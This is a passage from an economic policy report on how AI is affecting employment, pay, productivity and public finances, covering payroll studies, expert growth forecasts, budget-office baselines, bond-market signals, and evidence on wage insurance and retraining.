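There are also reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole gap. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18% to 9%. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, if AI replaces knowledge that colleges teach, or it may correctly remove an unrelated effect, such as the pandemic's damage to students' education.

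The timing of the decline is also a problem. Employment in exposed occupations boomed in 2020 relative to other occupations, and was already falling back before ChatGPT's release. It had returned to its pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the end of the boom doesn't fully explain the later decline. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll results every month, shows that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Causes other than AI probably explain the earlier part of the decline.

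The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and leaves out new ones. In the large national American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration, and revisions to the national survey's weights may explain some of that difference.

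Government records also show weaker employment among the young workers most exposed to AI. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compared industries within states and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but was stable in less exposed industries. Changes in interest rates might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the most exposed college subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

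### Why the Danish result looks different

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also found that fewer young people were working in exposed occupations in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official employment records, so they could check which employers had adopted AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut early-career jobs no more than workplaces that did not. Chatbots did not change average earnings or hours either, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%.

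The simplest explanation is that something other than AI reduced the hiring of young people. However, a comparison between firms can miss an effect that reaches all of them. If one accounting firm adopts AI and stops recruiting trainees, and another stops too because it expects to adopt AI soon or is losing clients to the first, AI has reduced employment at both firms and the difference between them is zero. The Danish comparison is also imperfect, because about 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them.

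As of late 2026, the Danish study's biggest limitation is that its data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do substantial projects. The data provide good evidence that early chatbots did not reduce employment at the firms that adopted them, but little evidence about the systems firms are buying now.

Karger and colleagues summarise two American studies that found less change. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) reported that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. This is compatible with the payroll findings, because young people in exposed occupations are a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. An 11% fall in employment in that group removes about half of 1% of all jobs, too little to change the national mix noticeably. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors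 had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

Whether AI-exposed work appears to have declined also depends on the starting date. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compared 2017–19 with 2023–26. Men's employment grew fastest in the most exposed occupations, while women's grew at about the same rate at every level of exposure. A comparison that starts before the pandemic therefore shows no general decline in exposed work.

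### Pay, vacancies and layoffs

Studies disagree more about pay than about employment. The job site Indeed found that advertised pay in exposed jobs had risen 5.7% more than elsewhere since ChatGPT's release, or 2.4% more after allowing for seniority, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimated that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% in heavily exposed occupations, mostly among low earners, with no effect on employment. In the ADP records, base pay hardly differed by exposure. The Indeed result is the weakest guide to what most workers earn, because advertisements cover only the jobs that firms want to fill, which are increasingly senior.

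Vacancies have fallen in Europe as well. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, based on vacancies registered with the French employment service. In the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure went with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release, compared with other occupations in the same sector. The figures were 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden. Unlike the American payroll data, the French data show a similar shortfall at every level of experience. This may be because not replacing a departing manager removes a vacancy immediately but barely changes a firm's total number of managers.

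Layoffs get more attention but are less informative. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. According to Business Today, employers cited AI for 116,175 cuts through August 2026, or about 14,500 a month. IBTimes Australia's *What Jobs Will AI Replace the Most in 2027?* gives a total of 121,401 through October, which leaves only about 2,600 a month for September and October. AI did not become less capable in September, so the count evidently depends on a few large announcements and on which reasons employers choose to give. Executives may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

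Goldman Sachs economists estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was eliminating a net total of about 16,000 American jobs a month. At that rate, a year's losses would equal roughly 0.1% of the labour force. Strong hiring in health care helped keep the unemployment rate at about 4.1% in September.

### Productivity and the building of data centres

Workers report larger benefits than their firms do. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees at organisations with AI thought it had improved their productivity. Yet nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Both groups could be right, since Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that the benefits are mostly in individual tasks. A firm gains little when an employee drafts a report an hour sooner but the report then waits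 a week for approval.

By a rough calculation, AI could have been saving 0.8% to 3.2% of all working hours nationally by the end of 2025. This assumes that the 5.7% of tasks that involve AI take up 5.7% of working time, and that AI saves 14% to 56% of that time, the range in the randomised trials. Over the three years since ChatGPT's release, the saving would have added 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people used all the saved time productively. The upper end is unlikely, since such trials tend to test tasks that suit AI. An effect near the lower end would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, since American productivity growth changed by 1.5 points between the decade after 1995 and the decade after 2005.

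Building AI also raises GDP, whether or not anyone benefits from using it, because national accounts include data centres in output as firms build them. The largest technology companies are investing roughly $600 billion in AI in 2026, equal to about 2% of American GDP, although they are spending some of it abroad.

AI's contribution to growth depends on how much investment increases, so it is not the same as that 2%. In a $30 trillion economy, a $150 billion rise in US AI investment over a year would add 0.5 percentage points to growth. If $90 billion of that rise went on imported chips and equipment, which statisticians subtract from GDP, the contribution would fall to 0.2 points. If investment stayed at the new level the following year, it would add nothing to that year's growth.

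Growth from using AI would instead raise output per hour in the law firms, banks and shops that buy it, and output per hour would stay higher after the construction boom ended. A government that mistakes a building boom for this kind of growth will overestimate its tax revenue for the period after investment levels off. Caution is reasonable here because Syverson doubts that AI alone started the recent rise in American productivity growth, and because nearly all the executives reported no effect so far.

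### Where a faster change would show first

So far, the economy as a whole has changed gradually. Change has been fastest among young workers in exposed occupations, but even there the gap has widened at a fairly steady pace for three and a half years. This is still serious for people who have just graduated, and it is too early to tell how much of it AI caused.

Steady change to date is weak evidence about the future. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that the labour market's response to AI so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. An occupation can look stable until AI undercuts its wages, so governments need timely data.

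| Measurement | Newest data | Available by | Sign of faster disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| French vacancies (IT-Online) | September 2026 | November 2026 | The shortfall grows sharply within a few quarters |
| American payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | June 2026 | August 2026 | The gap spreads to workers over 30, or more people lose jobs they already have |
| American employment records (Tucker) | Mid-2025 | May 2026 | Employment of young people falls in less exposed industries too |
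| Danish survey and records (Humlum and Vestergaard) | December 2024 | March 2026 | Firms that adopt AI cut more jobs than firms that don't |

Researchers' analysis accounts for part of each delay. Even so, if firms suddenly stopped hiring junior staff in January 2027, payroll data could show it by March, while a study like Tucker's might not show it until the end of the year. National surveys large enough to separate occupations by age take even longer. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare their results with the American Community Survey only up to 2024.

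The most important sign to watch for is a move from reduced hiring to dismissals, because firms can shrink much faster by dismissing people than by waiting for them to leave. There may already be an early hint of this in a study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. The payroll data also show faint signs of the gap among workers up to age 34.

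Unemployment figures are likely to show AI's effect on young workers late. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* found that employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labour force, for example from college. People who have never had a job don't appear in layoff counts and usually can't claim unemployment insurance. The unemployment rate also misses graduates who stay in education or give up looking for work, so the participation rate for people in their early twenties would show the effect sooner.

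## What economists and budget offices expect

A finance ministry can't work out how fast the economy will grow in the 2040s from four years of data on chatbots and early agents, so it has to rely on forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected the most complete set between October 2025 and February 2026, surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

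Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do in 2030. They then forecast growth, employment and inequality, both overall and under each scenario. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how quickly firms would adopt the technology, so participants had to judge that themselves.

| Scenario for 2030 | Software and office work | Robots and vehicles | Economists' average probability |
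|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days | Robots do dishes as fast as people; taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents | Robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

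The rapid scenario includes physical work, which makes it harder to meet than broadly human-level AI, but it requires AI to surpass people only at most tasks, which makes it easier. Superforecasters gave it a 12.6% chance and the public 18.1%.

### Economists' forecasts for 2050

The table gives the economists' medians. The growth figures are annual averages for 2045 to 2049, and the labour share is the part of national output that goes to workers.

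| | Recent level | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Karger and colleagues calculate that one extra percentage point of annual growth over 25 years would bring American output in 2050 to $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, compared with $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. The rapid scenario's 3.5% growth would still be slower than the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. The economists were far from certain, with a median 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in that scenario.

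AI experts expected more growth than economists did, but worse outcomes for workers. In the rapid scenario, they forecast growth of 5.3%, a labour share of 40% and unemployment of 8% (economists forecast 6% unemployment). They also put median household income at $95,000, $5,000 below the economists' figure, despite forecasting much faster growth.

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress but still forecast growth close to its recent rate, because they did not expect moderate progress to raise growth much by 2030. Their median growth forecasts for the five years to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the probabilities in the first table, these average 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. The most common reason they gave for not expecting faster growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers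 all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

Some of their other answers are harder to defend. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3.4% in 2024. Todd reported a figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025. If the two measures are comparable, more than a third of the rise expected by 2030 had happened before the survey closed.

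The economists also expected skilled trades and industrial work to shrink much more than office work. In the rapid scenario, blue-collar jobs fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while white-collar jobs stay at about a fifth. Superforecasters thought white-collar jobs would fall to 16%. The economists' forecast makes sense only if robots become cheap and common, whereas the job losses that researchers have tentatively linked to AI so far are among young office workers. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 with a standard rating of exposure to language models, and found no relationship. Demand for an occupation depends on much besides AI, but some relationship would have given more confidence in the forecasts.

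### Where the 10 million lost jobs come from

News coverage of a survey like this one tends to reduce it to a single number, and here the obvious candidate is the estimate that AI would cost about 10 million jobs. Karger and colleagues derived it in a footnote, by comparing the economists' participation forecasts for the rapid and slow scenarios:

1. In the rapid scenario, participation falls from 62% in February 2026 to 55.0% in 2050, a drop of 7 percentage points.
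2. In the slow scenario it falls to 59.2%, a drop of 2.8 points, which Karger and colleagues attribute to ageing and other causes unrelated to AI.
3. The difference, 4.2 points, is the part they attribute to AI.
4. The United States has about 270 million people aged 16 and over outside prisons, care homes and the armed forces, and 4.2% of 270 million is about 11 million.

They rounded this down to 10 million because the calculation is so rough. The population will probably grow by 2050, which would make the number larger.

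The estimate applies only if the rapid scenario happens, which economists gave a 14% chance. Their overall forecast for labor force participation is 58.3%, just 0.9 percentage points below their forecast for the slow scenario. The difference is about 2.4 million people.

"Lost jobs" is also a loose description, because the participation rate includes the unemployed. Economists expected unemployment of 6% in the rapid scenario and 5% in the slow one. Allowing for that difference, about 12 million fewer people would have jobs in the rapid scenario. Some of them may have left work willingly, though. The same economists expected the typical household to be richer in the rapid scenario, and richer people can afford to retire earlier. A government would need to respond very differently to 10 million early retirements than to 10 million people who had given up looking for work.

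### Whether economists disagree about AI or about the economy

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the difference in forecasts.

The researchers fitted one probability curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts overall, and another to those for the rapid scenario. From these curves and the probability the economist gave the rapid scenario, they worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled everyone's curves, measured the total spread with the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and divided it into four parts.

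| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy, given the level of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy, given the level of AI | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the level of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

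Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist being very unsure, rather than from disagreement among them. Their disagreements are overwhelmingly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.4% without rapid progress and 3.4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 2.7%, so a large disagreement about AI moves them only 0.2 percentage points apart. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 2% without it and 3% with it, while the other expects 3% and 4%. Their overall forecasts differ by one percentage point.

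But the second pair agree completely about AI, which adds one percentage point to growth in both forecasts. They disagree about how fast the economy would grow without it, perhaps because they have different expectations about immigration or ageing. The method counts this as disagreement about the economy at a given level of AI, so the 16.1% can include disagreement unrelated to AI, although the abstract of Karger et al. implies that it measures only disagreement about AI's effects. Some of it clearly is disagreement about AI's effects, because the middle half of economists' forecasts for growth to 2030 spanned 1.6 points in the rapid scenario (2.9% to 4.5%) and only 0.7 or 0.8 points in the other two.

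The method also treats slow and moderate progress as a single case, although this is where economists disagreed most about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The 16.1% attributed to disagreement about the economy also includes that disagreement. A rough correction, based on the spread of those probabilities and the 0.6-point gap between the two growth forecasts, would attribute about 14% of the variance to disagreement about the economy and about 2.5% to disagreement about AI, instead of 16.1% and 0.3%. The main finding still holds, but the contrast is much weaker.

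The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The low estimates mostly start from tasks that existing language models can help with. The very high ones, including the 18% a year from a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, assume that machines will eventually be able to do nearly everything.

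Economic assumptions still account for some of the differences within that list. In a model from Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, partly because the world in the model invests enormous sums in computing. Few of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed would accept that result, whatever they thought of the AI. Erdil, who led the work on the model, does not expect such growth in the next ten years either.

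The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different groups. Cunningham compared forecasters who range from Daron Acemoglu to Epoch AI. Karger and colleagues compared economists who mostly agree that AI will progress considerably by 2030 and probably won't surpass people at most work by then. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found both disputes in the wider debate about jobs. It reports that alarmed commentators expect fast progress and easy adoption, while others expect neither. It also reports a separate disagreement about how quickly AI will create new jobs.

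Even with better forecasts of AI, planners would still be uncertain about growth. If economists raised their probability for the rapid scenario from 14% to 40% and changed nothing else, their growth forecast for 2030 would rise only from 2.5% to 2.7%.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, of whom 121 met the criteria for inclusion. They had hoped to include Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of the 69 economists came from that group. Almost two-thirds of the economists had never published in one of the discipline's five top journals, and only 35% were in North America, although the questions were about the American economy. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented kinds of economist, which changed most results only slightly. This weighting can't correct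 for differences in views, and economists who think AI is overrated may not have wanted to spend eight hours on the survey.

Some answers were also inconsistent. For example, if an economist gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and their growth forecast within it has a standard deviation of 3 points (a variance of 9), that scenario alone contributes at least 1.8 to the variance of their overall forecast (0.2 × 9). An overall variance of only 1.4 would then be impossible, whatever they forecast for the other scenarios. Between 11% and 21% of economists' answers were inconsistent in this way, depending on the question, and Karger and colleagues left them out of the variance calculation. Poorly fitted curves may explain some of these cases. But people who think rapid progress is likely are more prone to this inconsistency, so leaving out their answers may have made disagreement about AI look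 smaller.

A more serious weakness is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while many of the forecasts are for 2050. Participants had to imagine the twenty years in between. Someone who assumes slow progress to 2030 could still expect broadly human-level AI in 2038, and would then include its effects in a forecast that Karger and colleagues treat as nearly free of AI. In that case, the difference between the two scenarios understates AI's effect on participation, and the estimate of 10 million is too low.

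The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth and participation. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards historical rates.

AI has also improved since the survey closed. In February 2026, the best models already completed half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, which is more than they can do in 2030 in the slow scenario, although real freelance jobs are messier than METR's tests. The major proofs in mathematics came months later. If the survey were repeated, respondents would probably give the slow scenario less than 38.6%, but their growth forecasts might not change much. LEAP's panellists answered some of the same questions in February 2026 and gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but Karger and colleagues found little difference in the panellists' economic forecasts.

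LEAP surveyed its panel about economic growth again between 16 June and 7 July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. In the earlier survey, the equivalent one-in-ten figures for the United States were 7% among economists and 9.3% among AI experts. LEAP's panel mixes economists with AI specialists, so a result close to the AI experts' is not good evidence that economists have changed their minds.

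The overall chance of 10% growth also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If rapid progress would bring a 10% chance of such growth, it contributes only 1.4 percentage points to the overall chance when its own probability is 14% (0.14 × 0.10), and 4 points when its probability is 40%. Slower progress to 2030 could still lead to very fast growth by 2050, which would raise both figures.

LEAP's experts expected poorer countries to gain much less. Even with rapid progress, their median growth forecast for emerging and developing economies was close to 6%, about the rate of the 2000s. Some panellists thought that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that poor countries would lose their usual way of becoming richer.

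Anthropic's economists published more extreme scenarios in September 2026, but gave no probabilities for them, so they are not forecasts. Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality* describes three scenarios for 2030. If AI takes on 4% of economic tasks, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. If it takes on about half of white-collar tasks, GDP is 8.3% higher. If it does virtually everything, GDP is 32.4% higher, annual growth reaches 15% and unemployment reaches 12%.

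In that last case, labour's share of income falls from about 60% to 45.2%. GDP is 1.324 times what it would have been without AI, so total pay is 59.8% of GDP without AI (1.324 × 45.2%). Workers as a group would earn almost the same as they would have anyway, and capital owners would receive the whole gain. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also expected a labour share of about 45% with rapid progress, but twenty years later. The scenarios exclude government responses and financial crises, either of which seems likely in an economy that changes so fast.

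### What official baselines assume about AI

The economists' 2.5% is low compared with such scenarios but higher than most official forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts for 2025 to 2029. Eight of them, including those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, was 2.8%. They found only two official forecasts for the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%.

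The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the baseline projection that Congress uses for its budget. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), published in February, projects average economic growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. CBO names the wider use of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth, but an ageing population and a slow-growing workforce offset this. According to the American Enterprise Institute, CBO added only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for AI, the first time it had made such an adjustment.

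That 0.1 points is a little above Acemoglu's task-based estimate and a little below Arnon's. But CBO based its forecast on developments up to 3 December 2025, before most of the past year's advances in AI. Elmendorf, CBO's former director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost but did not think anybody could know.

CBO calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would reduce federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. By that estimate, the government would borrow roughly $2.1 trillion less over the decade if growth averaged the surveyed economists' 2.5% instead of 1.8% and higher productivity explained all of the difference.

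The Trump administration's forecast is much more optimistic. It assumes growth of 3% a year, and productivity gains from AI appear to be a significant part of its reasoning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). With this growth, tariffs and lower interest rates, the administration projects that the deficit will halve over ten years. In February, Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters that officials were talking of 3% to 4% growth in 2026. In September, Li's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) reported growth of 2.1% over the previous four quarters. Growth so far has been closer to CBO's forecast, although one year is too short to refute a ten-year forecast.

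Li, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, put the economy's trend growth at 2%. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity had been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably came from causes that predate generative AI.

American output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year after 2022. In the CSIS article, the economist Philip Luck argues that growth picked up because firms had kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and later let their numbers shrink, which raises output per hour once without any new technology. The industries that had held on to the most workers cut hours the most after 2022, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours. But the industry productivity data end in 2024, so these findings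 provide little evidence about AI agents.

Luck warns that the government could borrow an extra $2.2 trillion over ten years if the recent faster productivity growth proves temporary. That figure seems to overstate the risk in CBO's baseline. CBO projects GDP growth of 1.8% and a slightly growing workforce, so it must expect output per worker to grow by less than 1.8%, well below the recent 2.4%. If its allowance for AI were entirely wrong, the cost would be nearer $300 billion. The $2.2 trillion estimate applies better to the administration's 3% growth projection.

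The IMF and the OECD have also published research on AI's effect on growth, which Cunningham summarises. IMF researchers estimated in 2025 that AI would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe over five years. OECD researchers put the gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years in countries such as the United States and Britain. The top of that range is more than half the OECD's entire growth forecast for the United States. Before adding such an estimate to an official baseline, a ministry should check whether the baseline already includes an allowance for AI, as CBO's does, to avoid counting the same gain twice.

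CBO and the surveyed economists disagree more about labor force participation than about growth. CBO expects the participation rate to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036, and to be about 62% in 2050. The economists expected 59.2% in 2050 even with slow AI progress. That difference of about three points, or 8 million people at today's population, has little to do with AI, yet it is about 70% as large as the 4.2-point difference between the economists' slow and rapid scenarios. CBO attributes its projected decline to changes in the make-up of the population, while many of the economists seem to have extended the downward trend of the past two decades. If participation falls faster than CBO projects, AI will therefore be only one possible explanation.

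Even very fast growth might not repair public finances. CBO projects a deficit of 6.7% of GDP in 2036. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut it by about 5 points, but side effects such as longer lifespans could undo more than half of that, leaving the deficit above 4% of GDP. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, said in October that growth would have to reach 5% to 6% a year to stabilise the debt if interest rates are between 4% and 5%, according to UA.News' *CBO chief estimates US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to stabilize debt*. Even in the rapid scenario, economists do not expect growth that fast, though AI experts do by 2050.

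### What interest rates may reveal

Swagel added that a strong economy usually raises interest rates. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this relationship to test what investors believe about AI. Halperin later co-wrote the survey by Karger and colleagues.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, long-term interest rates rise, after adjusting for inflation. Belief that AI will kill everyone would have a similar effect, because people would see little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether good or bad, they would already have driven long-term rates up. Rates were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect it within the next few decades.

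American ten-year government bonds yielded 4.1% at the end of 2025, according to CBO (2026), or roughly 2% a year after expected inflation. Suppose that each extra point of growth raises the inflation-adjusted interest rate by one point, and that AI raises growth by eight points from the eleventh year onwards. The rate is then 2% for ten years and 10% after that. If investors were certain of this, a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would yield about 7.3% a year after inflation. If they gave the faster growth an even chance, and priced the bond at the average of what it would be worth with and without that growth, it would yield 3.7%. If they gave it one chance in ten, the bond would yield 2.3%.

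Low rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but they don't rule out a modest chance of it. An increase from 2% to 2.3% is no larger than the changes that budget forecasters routinely attribute to other causes. CBO projects that the ten-year yield will rise to 4.3% by the end of 2028 because investors will want more compensation for holding long-term bonds. It also expects higher public debt to help keep rates above the average of the past decade. The yield on a ten-year bond bought in 2026 also provides almost no information about growth after 2036.

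The argument also depends on everyone sharing in the growth. If workers expect AI to take their jobs, they may save more, which pushes interest rates down. The few people who own most of the capital might expect to become very rich but may not want to spend much more than they already do. Most of the surveyed economists expected wealth to become more concentrated, so this objection is serious.

Investors could also be wrong. Forecasters of almost every kind have underestimated AI since 2024, and bond traders may have done no better. An investor who disagrees with the market can bet on higher rates, but may have to wait ten or twenty years to be proved right, and few funds would tolerate the losses in the meantime. Long-term bond prices therefore correct more slowly than the prices of assets on which a well-informed investor can profit within months.

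Even if investors are right, bond prices reflect their forecasts of growth rather than of AI. A trader who expected human-level AI in 2035 but thirty years of slow adoption would have no reason to demand a higher interest rate.

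## Planning for gradual change when the date is uncertain

A finance ministry can revise its growth forecast twice a year, but schools, pensions and unemployment insurance take much longer to change, so governments have to set many policies before they know when broadly human-level AI will arrive or how fast employers will adopt it. In 2016 the White House planned for human-level AI to arrive late and for change to be gradual.

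### The plan of 2016

The Executive Office of the President proposed three strategies: invest in AI, educate and train people for new kinds of work, and help workers who lose their jobs. The main federal training programme cost about $3 billion a year and trained only about 175,000 people. Raising its budget to $18 billion would have matched Germany's training spending as a share of GDP. At $6,000 a person, the increase would have retrained another 2.5 million people a year.

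Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance, and fewer than 20 states had the reserves to get through a year of recession. The plan would have restored 26 weeks of benefits in every state and added up to 52 more where unemployment was high or jobs were disappearing quickly. It also proposed wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference in wages.

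The plan offers little for anything more severe. Its passage headed "Preparing for all contingencies" is a single sentence, which says that job losses far beyond historical experience would probably require a more aggressive response, perhaps including job creation or a stronger safety net, but gives no threshold, cost or timetable. In a speech reprinted alongside the plan, Jason Furman argued against replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. He thought the danger was that workers would not get the good jobs automation creates, and he thought government should not give up on keeping them employed.

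The White House economists wrote that most of their strategies would be important regardless of AI, and this seems right for unemployment insurance, wage insurance and early schooling. But their reliance on training, like Furman's objection to a basic income, assumes that people will still do some work better than machines. The twenty-year judgement made it reasonable to leave the contingency plan at one sentence, since there would be time to write the rest. Public investment in AI has become less urgent because private companies now invest so much in it.

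### Evidence on wage insurance

The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Most participants had to take training, but those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. It paid up to half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, so someone who went from $40,000 a year to $32,000 could get up to $4,000 a year.

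Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit as a natural experiment. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could distort the comparison, so they subtracted the change at age 50 among workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed.

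Over four years, workers eligible for wage insurance spent about 16 fewer weeks (1.26 quarters) out of work. They also earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. This was a gain of about a quarter, since workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 on average over the same period. The programme paid for itself because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

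The benefit came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, and their employment advantage had disappeared after four years. An office worker who used wage insurance might therefore return quickly to a job that AI takes over next. Hyman and colleagues warn that their calculation might not hold for a much larger programme, in which subsidised workers could take jobs that others would have filled.

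Similar schemes in Canada and Germany had weaker results. The Canadian one required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, which many could not do, and the German one required them to apply before starting the new job. Few people took part in either, so the weaker results may be due more to these rules than to wage insurance itself.

### Evidence on retraining

Retraining has a worse record, especially in randomised trials. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reviews three large American studies. A trial of the Job Training Partnership Act, from 1987 to 1992, found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. A later trial of its successor found that intensive one-to-one counselling helped, but training brought no gain within 30 months. A study of Trade Adjustment Assistance matched participants with similar workers outside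 the programme and found that the participants earned slightly less after four years.

Programmes that train people for a particular employer or industry have done much better. Jacobs doubts that a national programme would get the same results, because such courses may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

Two recent studies of the current federal programme seem to disagree. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, by Jacobs and Canedy, examined over 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and found that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and that many returned to their old field. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, studied 1.9 million training courses and compared the trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Among workers from occupations highly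 exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because people moved into less exposed jobs.

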